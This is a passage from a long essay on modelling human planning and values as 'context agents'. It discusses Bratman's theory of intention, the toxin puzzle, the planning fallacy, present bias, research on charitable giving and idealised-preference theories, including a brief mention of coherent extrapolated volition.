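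Students still recognised a use for unexpected objects about three times in four, so the results don't support the strongest version of the theory, in which people recognise only the opportunities they anticipated. However, they were following instructions to look for a use for each object. Someone walking past a shop while thinking about work has no such instructions and probably misses many more opportunities.

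In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) criticise another assumption, which is that people keep unfinished goals in a stack and always return to the newest one first, like an agent whose MDPs call one another. They argue that theorists adopted the stack as a convenient simplification and later mistook it for a finding. When a task doesn't dictate the order, people don't reliably return to their most recent goal first, and they systematically forget some kinds of goals.

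Altmann and Trafton instead treat goals as ordinary memories. The most active goal directs behaviour, and old goals fade gradually and interfere with new ones. A person can recall a postponed goal only with the help of a cue that was available both when they set the goal aside and when they return to it. Altmann and Trafton tested the model against people's times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Students in Patalano and colleagues' study had only imagined the Vaseline when they made their plans, so picturing a cue while planning may sometimes be enough for it to work later.

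A context agent has no stack either, so the shopper who reached the shop and forgot her batteries may be more realistic than she first seemed. But people can do better than she did. If she had pictured the battery rack by the till while still on her bicycle, seeing it later would probably have reminded her.

### Plans that people consult

The participants in the errand study never went to the shops. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a thesis she turned into a book two years later, Suchman (1985) argues that theories of planning go wrong when they are applied to how people act in real situations. She begins with an anthropologist's comparison of two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and relates each move to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves,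 the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he can't describe his course.

Suchman claims that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however carefully it was planned. People leave their plans vague because they can't foresee the circumstances in which they will act. On her view, a plan is a resource they draw on, along with whatever the situation offers, and doesn't determine what they do. Describing an action afterwards as carrying out a plan leaves out the improvising.

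She argues against the idea that a plan works like a computer program, which Miller, Galanter and Pribram had stated almost in those words in 1960. One difficulty for this idea is that a driver who brakes when a child runs into the road does so intentionally, but without having planned to. We could say that he formed a plan too quickly to notice, but then it becomes hard to distinguish a deliberate action from a reflex.

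Suchman also describes machines built on this idea. The program controlling the robot Shakey checked its progress through a plan and assumed that the robot had made each move. It used a camera to find the robot's position only when the estimated error had grown large enough. Suchman studied people using a photocopier whose computerised help system relied on a similar model of its users. She concluded that the system's insensitivity to their particular circumstances was a fundamental limitation.

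Vera and Simon (1993) defended the older approach in *Situated Action*. They said their opponents claimed that planning is irrelevant to everyday activity, and they rejected that claim. Some theorists may have held it, but Suchman's thesis is more moderate, since she counts plans among the things people use.

The moderate version seems right, but most of the models can allow for it. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's robot works out only its next step in detail, and a context agent replans after every muscle movement. Circumstances also can't explain behaviour by themselves. Two people standing at the same corner will turn different ways if one is going to the vet and the other to the newsstand. The useful question is how much a plan settles in advance, which probably varies a great deal between a sea voyage and a trip to buy tofu.

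### Making coffee without a goal

A different objection concerns routine actions. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained a neural network to make coffee and tea in a simulation. At each step, the network received information about the objects it was looking at and holding, and produced the next action. Its internal state carried over between steps, so it could keep track of its place in the task. No separate part of the network represented a goal such as "add sugar", but it still learned both tasks. When the researchers added random noise to its internal state, it made slips like those of distracted people, such as leaving out a stage or repeating one. More noise produced disorganised behaviour resembling that of some patients with brain damage.

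If this is how people make coffee, a theorist can describe them as adding sugar in order to sweeten the drink, but nothing in their heads need correspond to that goal. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice, whose own earlier model had an explicit hierarchy of goals, disagreed in *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior* (2006). They used further simulations to argue that the network had trouble reproducing the flexibility of human behaviour, and that explaining this flexibility requires goals that cause actions. Botvinick and Plaut replied that this criticism mistook the details of one network for limits of the whole approach.

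Both kinds of model can reproduce normal coffee-making and plausible slips, so more recordings of people making coffee won't help much in choosing between them. Changing the situation would be more informative. Suppose someone has always sweetened her coffee from packets and her tea from a bowl, and one morning there are no packets. If "add sugar" is a goal she can achieve in two ways, she should reach for the bowl immediately. We would have no particular reason to expect this from a network that had learned only the two usual sequences.

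We could also tell her that the coffee is for a guest who can't have sugar. If one goal controls both ways of adding it, she should drop both at once. If she has only learned sequences, she might remember to leave out the packet but still reach for the bowl when the packets run out. Neither test would be decisive on its own, because a network with broader experience might learn to do what people do. Both sides would have to specify what their models have learned before seeing the results.

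The pattern of slips could also help show whether goals or learned sequences control routine action. If goals do, people should sometimes use the wrong method for the right purpose, such as sweetening with honey instead of sugar, even when the two methods require quite different movements. If learned sequences do, slips should be most common where two tasks pass through similar-looking situations, whatever the purpose of the next step.

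This dispute doesn't affect the errand study much, since planning an unfamiliar set of errands isn't routine. It matters more for the most detailed parts of a context agent's plans, because the definition gives the agent a reward function even when it is tying its shoes, and people may not need one for that.

### A context agent with errands to run

*Hierarchical planning* is more flexible than successive refinement. For example, a problem with a bicycle light can open the context for planning a shopping trip. The errand protocol tests how far this flexibility goes.

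Suppose a context agent has chosen "go to the vet" in its day context. The transition function T opens a walking context that rewards reaching the vet quickly. On the way, the agent passes the newsstand. The cyclist had a reason to buy batteries within her cycling context because they would help her ride, but the magazine won't get the agent to the vet any sooner, so stopping for it in the walking context only wastes time. The agent can't change the reward function that T has set.

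The agent gets another chance to buy the magazine when it returns to the day context, where R₀ may give the magazine some value. But it can stop and buy the magazine only if the theorist has already put a state for being beside the newsstand into the day context, as with the broken light.

The vegetables are a harder case. A context agent works out its current state from what it has done and observed, but the planner hadn't done or observed anything new when he realised that the vegetables would rot. If a context agent reached the same conclusion in a grocery context, it would have nowhere to store that conclusion, and it would choose the grocery again the next time it opened the day context. The planner could get round this problem by writing things down, as he did with the film times. Writing is a real-world action and reading is an observation, so a context agent could use a sheet of paper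 as its blackboard. But people also remember many of their conclusions without writing them down.

The definition therefore needs a memory for the results of planning. Let m be the conclusions the agent has reached so far. T would take m into account and return an updated version along with the new context and reward function:

(c′, R′, m′) = T(c, a, m)

The agent would work out its state in each context from m as well as from its history. In the grocery context, it could then record in m that the vegetables will rot, and in the day context it could put off buying them. Memory would also help the cyclist who kept switching between "ride to the shop" and "buy batteries". Once m included the decision to buy batteries at the shop, she could be in a new state in her cycling context and start pedalling. To resemble a person's memory, m would have to be imperfect, with the agent recalling conclusions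 mainly when something in the current situation is linked to them.

Memory alone wouldn't let the agent change a goal in the middle of a plan. It would also need a rule that takes the current reward function and m and returns a revised reward function. The rule could change "reach the vet quickly" to "reach the vet by 11:20, stopping for anything on the list that takes less than five minutes". A rule that revised only handed-down goals like this one, and left R₀ unchanged, could account for all the planner's extra stops.

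Letting discoveries rewrite R₀ as well would be a much bigger step. With no limits on the rewriting, the model could fit any behaviour and would lose the fixed, understandable goal that Steiner wanted it to have. But some people probably do change in this way. One of the planner's optional errands was to look round two luxury apartments. If he had gone in only to browse and come out determined to move, a new route through the same errands wouldn't describe the change in what he wanted.

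## Commitment to plans and failure to carry them out

Someone who has decided to move house, unlike someone who would merely like to, gives notice to his landlord, turns down a dinner on moving day, and stops asking himself whether to go. In the comments on *Hierarchical planning*, a reader asked Steiner whether he knew the work of Michael Bratman, a philosopher who has written extensively about this kind of commitment. Steiner hadn't read any, and worried that Bratman might dwell on what human planning "really is" instead of asking which models are useful. The worry seems unnecessary, because Bratman defines an intention by its role in planning, and nothing in a context agent plays that role.

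### What an intention does

Bratman (1987) argued that an *intention* is a commitment to a plan, not a belief, a desire, or a combination of the two. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) had already pointed out one difference between intending and wanting. He can rationally want to play basketball and to finish his paper today, even though he knows he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

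*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives a longer example. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This settles where he will be that night, so his wife can plan to meet him. It also means he must work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would do, but he also intends to see an old friend that afternoon, which rules the limousine out. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. When the time comes, he sets off without reconsidering whether to fly.

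Bratman gives two reasons why people plan ahead instead of deciding everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, which people may not have when they need to act, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later plans.

People can aim at something without intending it. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Each shot is difficult, so it makes sense to try for both. But if he intended to hit each target, his intentions would conflict with his beliefs. He concludes that he intends only to try for each. An observer who assumed that people intend everything they aim at would wrongly judge him irrational.

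### Two equally good routes

Suppose the shopper can walk to the shop by the canal or over the hill, and both routes take 12 minutes. A utility function gives them the same score, so it allows either and doesn't show which one she has settled on. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that to intend something is to judge, without qualification, that it is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports Bratman's objection. If the judgement is that one route is better than the other, she can't intend to take either, since she knows that neither is better. If the judgement is only that a route is no worse, she intends to take both, since that is true of each. On Bratman's theory, she simply picks one and then takes that choice for granted in the rest of her planning.

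A context agent can also pick a route, but it can't commit to one, because it returns to its starting context after every real-world action. This hardly matters once it is walking. After a minute along the canal, it is 11 minutes from the shop by that route and 13 minutes by the other. Before it leaves home, though, both routes take the same time. If it breaks ties at random and performs five actions, such as putting on its coat, before the routes diverge, it chooses a route six times. The chance that all six choices agree is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

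This is harmless unless something else depends on the route, such as where to tell a friend to wait. Even if the agent always broke ties in favour of the canal, it would switch as soon as it learned that the hill was ten seconds faster, while most people who had settled on the canal wouldn't bother.

If the agent had a memory for its conclusions, as the errand planner seemed to need, it could store "take the canal". To make that a commitment, we would also have to specify when the agent may reconsider it.

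### When to think again

Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to act on once her view of the facts has changed. Bratman thinks this underrates the time and effort of changing one's mind. Suppose he has chosen a play over a piano concert and finds at the theatre that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he thought it over, he might now prefer the concert, but he would have to work out how to get there and might miss the start of both. He should reconsider only if the gain from switching outweighs the time and effort of thinking about it.

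People usually can't tell whether a surprise justifies changing a plan without thinking the plan through again, so they rely on habits about when to reconsider. We can compare these habits using invented numbers. Suppose that a hundred surprises come up in a year, that reconsidering takes effort equal to a loss of 1 each time, and that in ten of the cases it would lead to a change worth 6.

| Habit | Gains | Costs | Total |
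|---|---|---|---|
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reconsider | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Reconsider after 20 big surprises, which include 8 of the 10 cases | 48 | 20 | 28 |

The last habit is the best of these, although it makes her stick to the wrong plan twice a year. Bratman holds that if her habit is good enough over the long run, it is reasonable for her to follow it even on those two occasions. Other people also find it easier to make plans with someone who doesn't reconsider too readily.

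J. J. C. Smart objected to moral theories that tell people to follow whichever rules have the best consequences. He argued that if someone accepts a rule only for its consequences, and can see that breaking it this time would be better, then keeping it is "superstitious rule-worship". The same objection seems to apply to sticking to a plan for the sake of a good habit.

Bratman replies that if it is obvious to a person that she would do better to reconsider, even allowing for the trouble it takes, then she must reconsider, unless she has some reason to distrust her judgement. The habits apply only when this isn't obvious. This seems to answer Smart, but it makes commitment fairly weak, since an intention then protects a plan only from doubts that the person hasn't resolved.

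Bratman also cannot strengthen it by saying that deciding to do something adds a reason to do it. Suppose the canal is worth 5 and the hill 6, and choosing a route adds 2 to its value. Someone who foolishly chose the canal would then be right to take it, because it would now be worth 7. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and Bratman rejects it.

He has since argued that consistent, stable plans are more than useful. In a Stanford News interview, *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*, he called a kind of coherence "essential to our self-governance". Others think there are no special requirements on intentions, only reasons for and against actions. Tenenbaum's *Minimalism about Intention* aims to return the main role in practical rationality to actions. This dispute matters for how an idealised person would treat her plans, but for predicting people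 it is enough that they tend not to revise their plans.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which you are paid for forming an intention but gain nothing by carrying it out. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your bank account hours before the time to drink it.

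By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know now that you will see it this way, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could intend to. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning doesn't count as intending to drink. The contract also forbids tricks, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

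Kavka concluded that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it.

Edward McClennen recommended being *resolute*, which means forming the intention to drink the toxin and then drinking it. A person with this policy gets the million. McClennen thought Bratman's own case for stable plans supported the policy, since people gain from being able to coordinate with their future selves. David Gauthier reached a similar view. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2022) sets out his test, which says that it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so makes your life go better than if you had never made any commitment. Drinking the toxin passes this test because a million dollars and a day of illness is better than neither.

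Some commitments fail the test. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises Gauthier, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect doing so to leave you worse off than if you had never formed the intention. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to close his shop if his staff strike, and they strike anyway. Closing would leave him worse off than if he had never made the threat, so he shouldn't do it.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, Bratman would not drink the toxin. By the afternoon, drinking obviously gains nothing, so his limit on the habit of sticking to plans applies. This seems right about the afternoon, but someone known to reason this way can't earn the million, which is offered for intending to drink. Any theory on which people should abandon a plan once it stops benefiting them has this drawback when others reward the plan itself. Others often do so in ordinary life, where people are reluctant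 to arrange to meet a friend who always reconsiders at the last minute.

A context agent would fail the scan for a simpler reason. At midnight it has no stored plan for the next afternoon. The scanner could only check what the agent would do when it planned again, and by then the money would already be in the bank, so the agent wouldn't drink.

### Software that keeps its plans

Programmers have built commitment into machines with the *belief–desire–intention* design, which draws on Bratman's theory. A program of this kind keeps separate records of its beliefs, its goals, and the plans it has adopted. It usually chooses its plans from a library that the programmer wrote. In each cycle, it takes in new events, considers which plans to adopt, carries out a step, and drops plans that are finished or have become impossible. An adopted plan therefore persists from one action to the next.

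This saves a lot of planning. Suppose making a plan takes 3 seconds, and the plan has ten steps of 1 second each. A program that plans once finishes in 13 seconds. One that plans again before every step, as a context agent does, takes 40 seconds. Stored plans also give the program something to check new plans against, much as Bratman's plan to see his friend ruled out the limousine. But a stored plan can go out of date. If the goal disappears after the second step and the program doesn't check, it wastes the remaining 8 seconds.

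David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off in 1991 with simulated agents that scored points by reaching holes in a grid before the holes disappeared. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and cautious ones when it changed fast. A context agent is as cautious as possible, but someone who lives in a fairly stable town would do better to be bolder.

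Bratman suggested that a programmer needn't worry about rule-worship. She can install whatever strategy works best over the long run, even one that never reconsiders, and a program with that strategy would collect the million and drink the toxin. Only she weighs the consequences, while the program just follows the strategy. This would be less clear for a program that could ask why it had the strategy and whether to keep it.

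### From intending to doing

In Bratman's theory, an intention normally controls what a person does when she sees that the time to act has come. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that tested how far changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group received a treatment that strengthened their intentions, for example to exercise or use sunscreen. Intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation (a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another), but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

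The gap may partly reflect how intentions were measured. Participants usually rated statements like "I intend to exercise next week" on a scale. Someone whose rating rises from 4 to 6 may want to exercise more without having decided to do so, in which case she may have no intention in Bratman's sense. Webb and Sheeran also found that intentions had less influence where people had little control over the behaviour or could act out of habit.

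Settling the details of a plan in advance should help people carry it out, if unsettled details are what stops them. Peter Gollwitzer proposed *if-then plans*, which have the form "if X happens, I will do Y", such as "if I finish lunch, I will go straight to the gym." The plan links a cue to an action, so the person doesn't have to remember her goal or deliberate when the moment comes. In a meta-analysis of 642 tests, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and were strongly motivated.

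Some large field trials have found small effects or none. In 2011, Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported that asking employees to write down a date and time for a flu vaccination raised the share who got one from 33% to 37%. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to choose the days and times of their visits over the next two weeks, and found no effect on attendance among 877 people. Choosing a time isn't quite an if-then plan, and going to the gym repeatedly is harder than getting one injection. Still, adding detail to an intention doesn't guarantee that a person will act on it.

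### Plans that don't fit the day

Some plans fail because they allow too little time. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. They had also estimated how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and even those estimates averaged only 49 days. In further studies, people who thought aloud about a deadline mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken them before.

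People planning errands make the same mistake. In *Estimation of Time Requirements During Planning*, Barbara Hayes-Roth (1980) asked 20 students how long each of 48 errands would take them. About a week later, she asked them to plan several outings using those errands. She then added the students' earlier estimates to the walking times from the map. When there was ample time for every errand, the plans fit the time available. In the other three conditions, they overran by more than 50% on average. The students left out more errands when time was short, but not nearly enough.

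Hayes-Roth used the students' own estimates, so they can't simply have been ignorant of how long errands take. Something about planning made them forget or adjust the estimates they had given a week before. She tested two explanations.

People may also plan in units that are too large. One study asked 18 adults to estimate the times for one set of errands as wholes, and for another set in parts, such as entering the shop, finding the item and waiting in line. The estimates made in parts were 22% longer. This is weak evidence, because with so few people the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual one. But a context agent would make the same mistake if its day context allowed ten minutes for a shop visit and left out the wait in line.

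The other explanation was wishful thinking. Hayes-Roth gave 31 students some problems with important errands and others with less important ones. Their plans overran by 39% when the errands were important and 28% when they were less important. The students underestimated the time needed for the important errands by 30.5% and for the others by 16.6%. On average they overestimated walking times, but by less when the errands were more important.

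Nearly every model so far has trouble accounting for this result. In an MDP, changing the rewards doesn't change the probabilities, but these students seem to have thought that an errand would take less time because they wanted to get it done. An observer who assumed that a student's beliefs were accurate would misread her plan. He might conclude that she doesn't mind being late, when she expects to be on time.

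Hayes-Roth also wondered why people don't learn from experience. A person who gets home late learns that her plan failed but not which estimate was wrong, and she can blame the traffic rather than her planning.

### A plan made on Monday

People also abandon plans when they have plenty of time and know what the job involves. One explanation is *present bias*, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever happens now. In the simplest version of a model that the economist David Laibson popularised in 1997, she values a series of rewards at

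U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …), with β < 1.

Here u₀ is today's reward, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The same β multiplies all future rewards. Fuller versions also discount each extra day of delay by a constant factor.

Suppose that on Monday the shopper considers cycling to a distant market on Tuesday evening. The effort of the ride would be worth −6 to her on Tuesday, and the vegetables would be worth 8 on Wednesday. Her β is 0.7.

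- On Monday, the trip is worth 0.7 × (−6 + 8) = 1.4, so she plans to go.
- On Tuesday, it is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, so she stays at home.

She has learned nothing new, and both values come from the same formula. On Monday, β reduced the weight of the effort and the vegetables equally because both were in the future, but on Tuesday it reduced only the weight of the vegetables. Discounting by a constant factor per day wouldn't produce this reversal. If every day of delay multiplied a reward by 0.9, the trip would be worth 1.08 on Monday and 1.2 on Tuesday, and she would go.

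If the market opens every evening, she may never get there. On Tuesday, it again looks worth 1.4 to go the next day, so she plans to go on Wednesday and then abandons that plan too. If she foresaw this, she would be willing to give up as much as 1.4 on Monday to make sure she went, perhaps by promising to fetch a neighbour's vegetables as well.

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) tested whether people stick to their plans by having them divide tedious tasks between two dates, then letting them choose again when the first date arrived. People tended to put off more of the work than they had first planned. The researchers found much less present bias in choices about money, perhaps because people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. People who put off more work were also more likely to accept an offer that would hold them to their earlier choice, which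 suggests that some of them expected to change their minds.

### Preference, context or will

A neighbour who heard the shopper's plan on Monday and saw her at home on Tuesday couldn't tell from this why she stayed. If her preferences follow the formula, her ranking of the two evenings has changed, but the way she values things hasn't. The formula fits both the description that she has a new preference on Tuesday and the description that she has had one present-biased preference all along.

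A change of context could also explain why she stayed in. On Monday she planned in a context for the week's meals, which included the vegetables. On Tuesday evening, tired after work, she may have been planning in a context for the evening, with states like "on the sofa" and "out in the cold" and nothing about Wednesday's dinner. A reminder could help distinguish this from present bias. If she had left the vegetables out of her context, mentioning them might get her onto her bicycle. If she had already counted them at 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, the reminder should make no difference. The test isn't perfect, because a reminder from a neighbour may also make her feel embarrassed about staying in.

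Suppose a woman plans to visit the market on Tuesday but stays on the sofa instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *akrasia*, which is acting against one's own better judgement, from a failure of will. If she still thought she ought to go, she was akratic. If she had come to think that staying in was best, she wasn't akratic, but her will may still have failed. The philosopher Richard Holton describes weakness of will as too easily giving up a resolution that was made to withstand that kind of temptation. A casual plan to visit the market might not count as a resolution, in which case dropping it would not be a failure of will.

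Bratman's reply to Smart seems to support staying on the sofa, since that is obviously better by Tuesday's figures. He later proposed a *no-regret condition*. Roughly, a person can have reason to stick to a plan if she would later be glad she did and would regret giving it up. The shopper would be glad of the vegetables on Wednesday, but someone who drank the toxin would have nothing to be glad about, since the money was already his. According to *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman, 2017), Bratman first defended stable intentions as useful, but later based this condition on an account of what makes an action fully the agent's own.

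The condition doesn't explain why the shopper's opinion on Wednesday should count on Tuesday, or what could move her to act on it. *Guard against temptation* addresses both questions by distinguishing the person at one moment from the person over time, similar to how other theories divide her into subagents. On the sofa, the shopper can think of herself as part of the longer-lived person and do her share of that person's plan. This describes how someone might resist temptation, but it doesn't predict who will. A separate question is whether she should plan the trip at all if she expects to give in.

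Theorists who use the formula to judge what is good for people often set β to 1, which amounts to favouring the plan the shopper made on Monday. That seems reasonable here, because by Wednesday she would again agree with that plan. It is less clearly reasonable if she makes the same plan every week for a year and never goes. Her Monday plans might then be better evidence of the kind of person she would like to be than of what she values.

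## A person trying to do good, observed and idealised

Steiner's second question was which context agent corresponds to an idealised person trying to do good. To idealise such a person, we need to know what people do now when they try to do good, and which parts of that behaviour they would want to keep. Charitable giving is useful evidence because researchers can compare how much donors give with how many people or birds their money helps.

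### Nets for birds

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds polluted with oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The groups offered $80, $78 and $88 on average. If these sums measured how much people value birds, the first 2,000 would be worth $80 and the next 198,000 together only $8.

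Hardly anyone would defend those values. But each group saw only one number, so people couldn't easily judge whether 2,000 birds was a lot, and nobody had to pay. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) attributes this kind of insensitivity to donors' feelings, which respond to images and stories but hardly to numbers. *Frozen by stress* describes an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich in which people offered about as much to save one panda as to save four when the appeal was emotional.

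Giving also makes people feel good, which economists call a *warm glow*. A utility function that included this feeling could predict the answers about the birds, because $80 might buy the same glow in every group. But it would imply that people were paying for the feeling rather than to help the birds. Most of them would probably deny this, as the woman with the umbrella would deny that she likes getting soaked on late mornings. More plausibly, they cared about the birds but failed to take the number into account.

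### A girl's photograph

The *identifiable victim effect* is a tendency to give more to a particular person in need than to people described only by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested it on 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. Each earned $5 for an unrelated survey, then received a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and short description of a little girl, and others had facts about hunger in Africa. Half the people first read a short lesson explaining that specific victims usually provoke stronger reactions than statistics do.

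| Average gift | Facts about hunger | Picture of a girl |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| After the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. The researchers wondered whether people had taken it as a hint that they were giving her too much. To check, they ran another version with 99 people, half of whom instead read that people give less to statistical victims. They concluded that the wording didn't explain the result.

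Small and colleagues claim only that the $2.83 and $1.17 are inconsistent, not that the first is too much or the second too little. All the letters said the money would go towards the same food crisis, so a utility function over outcomes gives no reason for the difference. An earlier field experiment is even harder to explain by outcomes. People gave more towards a house for a needy family if the charity had already chosen the family than if it was about to choose one, although nobody learned which family it was.

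However, the effect may not be real. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, did not find it when they replicated Small's study. They also reanalysed the experiments from an earlier review, which had found a weak average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving. After allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated the correlation at 0.002. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also found no difference between appeals about one victim and many. It suggests that previous results may conflict partly because some donors think more analytically than others.

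Another team repeated an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov with 1,835 Americans, who imagined donating up to $5 towards a drug for either one sick child or eight. The drug cost $500,000 in both cases, so a dollar would do eight times as much good for the group. People offered about as much for one child as for eight, whether or not they saw names and photographs. The $5 limit may have hidden a difference, and people handed money by a researcher may give what they think she expects, as in dictator games. Still, the evidence that people neglect the number of victims has held up better than the evidence that they favour a single identified one. A theorist who added a special concern for identified victims to the human utility function might have been modelling something that doesn't exist.

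### Passing over the better charity

People's neglect of numbers matters because charities differ so much in what they achieve. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, say that the best charities are hundreds of times more effective than typical ones, yet few donors make effectiveness a priority. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to Increase Effective Altruism* (2021), a $100 donation can save someone from trachoma, a disease that causes blindness, while training one guide dog costs $50,000, or 500 times as much.

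People who give to guide dog charities may not know that other charities do more good, or they may know and not mind. *The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) found evidence of both. Correcting donors' misconceptions and telling them which charities were most effective improved their choices, but some still knowingly preferred a less effective charity they felt emotionally connected to. Members of the effective altruism movement, who are committed to giving where it does the most good, had neither the misconceptions nor the preference.

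The misconceptions are errors by the donors' own standards. A study by Baron and Szymanska found that people prefer charities with low overheads, and a later replication with 1,403 Americans found the same, with a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. Suppose one charity spends 5% of its income on administration and treats 50 people for every $10,000 it receives, while another spends 20% and treats 80. A donor who chooses the first because it wastes less is using low overheads as a sign of effectiveness, but her money will treat fewer people. The replication also found that people prefer to help their own country. That preference is harder to call an error, because a donor can keep it even when she knows her money would do more abroad.

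One way to find out whether a preference reflects a value is to test whether people keep it when it means helping fewer people. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) did this in ten studies with 9,187 participants. In the weak form of each test, two medical projects were equally efficient and differed only in, say, the patients' age. In the strong form, they also differed in efficiency. People were willing to help fewer children instead of more adults, but not fewer identified victims instead of more unidentified ones. They seem to stand by their preference for children, but to treat whether a victim is identified as a tie-breaker at most.

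### Goods that depend on a motive

Some apparent failures to do the most good may come from values that are hard to see in the results of an action. In *A Morality Fit for Humans*, Pettit (2023) argues that goods such as friendship, love and respect exist only when people act from the right disposition. Suppose the shopper takes soup to a friend who has flu. She gives him friendship as well as soup only if she does it because he is her friend. If her reason were that it was the most useful thing she could do that evening, she would have abandoned him for any needier stranger.

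Even a utility function over whole histories has this problem. Two histories can contain the same soup and conversation and differ only in what she would have done in circumstances that never arose. A theorist can distinguish them only by including her dispositions in the description of each history.

Pettit thinks that consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences, can count friendship as a consequence. The shopper values her own friend in particular, but anyone can value people acting as friends to their friends. However, if she works out the consequences before every visit, she isn't acting as a friend. Pettit's solution is *virtual control*. Someone who has to keep people from using a door can read a book, provided that he would hear anyone coming and get up. Similarly, the shopper can agree to help her friend move to a new flat without calculating,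 as long as she would notice a warning sign, such as a request to help move a body, and think again.

A context agent can work in much the same way. "Visit my friend" opens a context in which the reward concerns only the friend. The agent can call off the visit from its starting context, provided the starting context has a state for the warning sign.

Pettit's argument probably doesn't vindicate the people who gave more when they saw the girl's picture. On his account, you value something if you desire it reliably enough that you can count on yourself to act on that desire despite temptations. A preference that disappears after people read a paragraph about social science doesn't seem to meet that standard. A man who gives every year to the hospice that cared for his mother, knowing that his money could do more elsewhere, has a better case.

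### Advisers who know everything

Asking what donors would stand by if they were better informed is an informal version of a theory the philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986. He argued that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

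Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and stressed that the idealised person is an adviser and not an example to copy. Suppose a man has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A perfectly rational version of him would shake hands, but would advise the actual man to leave the court.

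David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the knowledge such an adviser needs. To compare the lives a person could lead, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. But someone who has lived many worldly lives can't also know what it is like to grow up in a sheltered religious community and know nothing else. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, memories of the earlier ones affect how he experiences the later ones. Forgetting each life before starting the next would avoid this, but he would then somehow have to recover all the memories at the end and hold them together. Connie Rosati (1995) added that a being able to take in so many points of view might be too unlike the person for its opinions to have any authority over her.

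These objections are strongest when the question is how to live, and weaker when it is narrower. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration but doesn't need to know every life Lonnie might have led, and a donor's adviser can learn a lot from the price of a guide dog.

### Whether there is one answer

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, proposed directing a very powerful AI by humanity's idealised wishes. He called these its *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone trying to help Fred should give him box B. Yudkowsky expected harder cases, in which people's extrapolated wishes would conflict or be unpredictable, and he wanted the AI to act only where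 those wishes agreed.

Using idealisation to find one model of a person involves an argument like this:

1. Certain changes, such as more knowledge and longer reflection, would improve her.
2. Every acceptable way of making those changes would give her the same values in the end.
3. So those are the values of the idealised person, and one agent model can state them.

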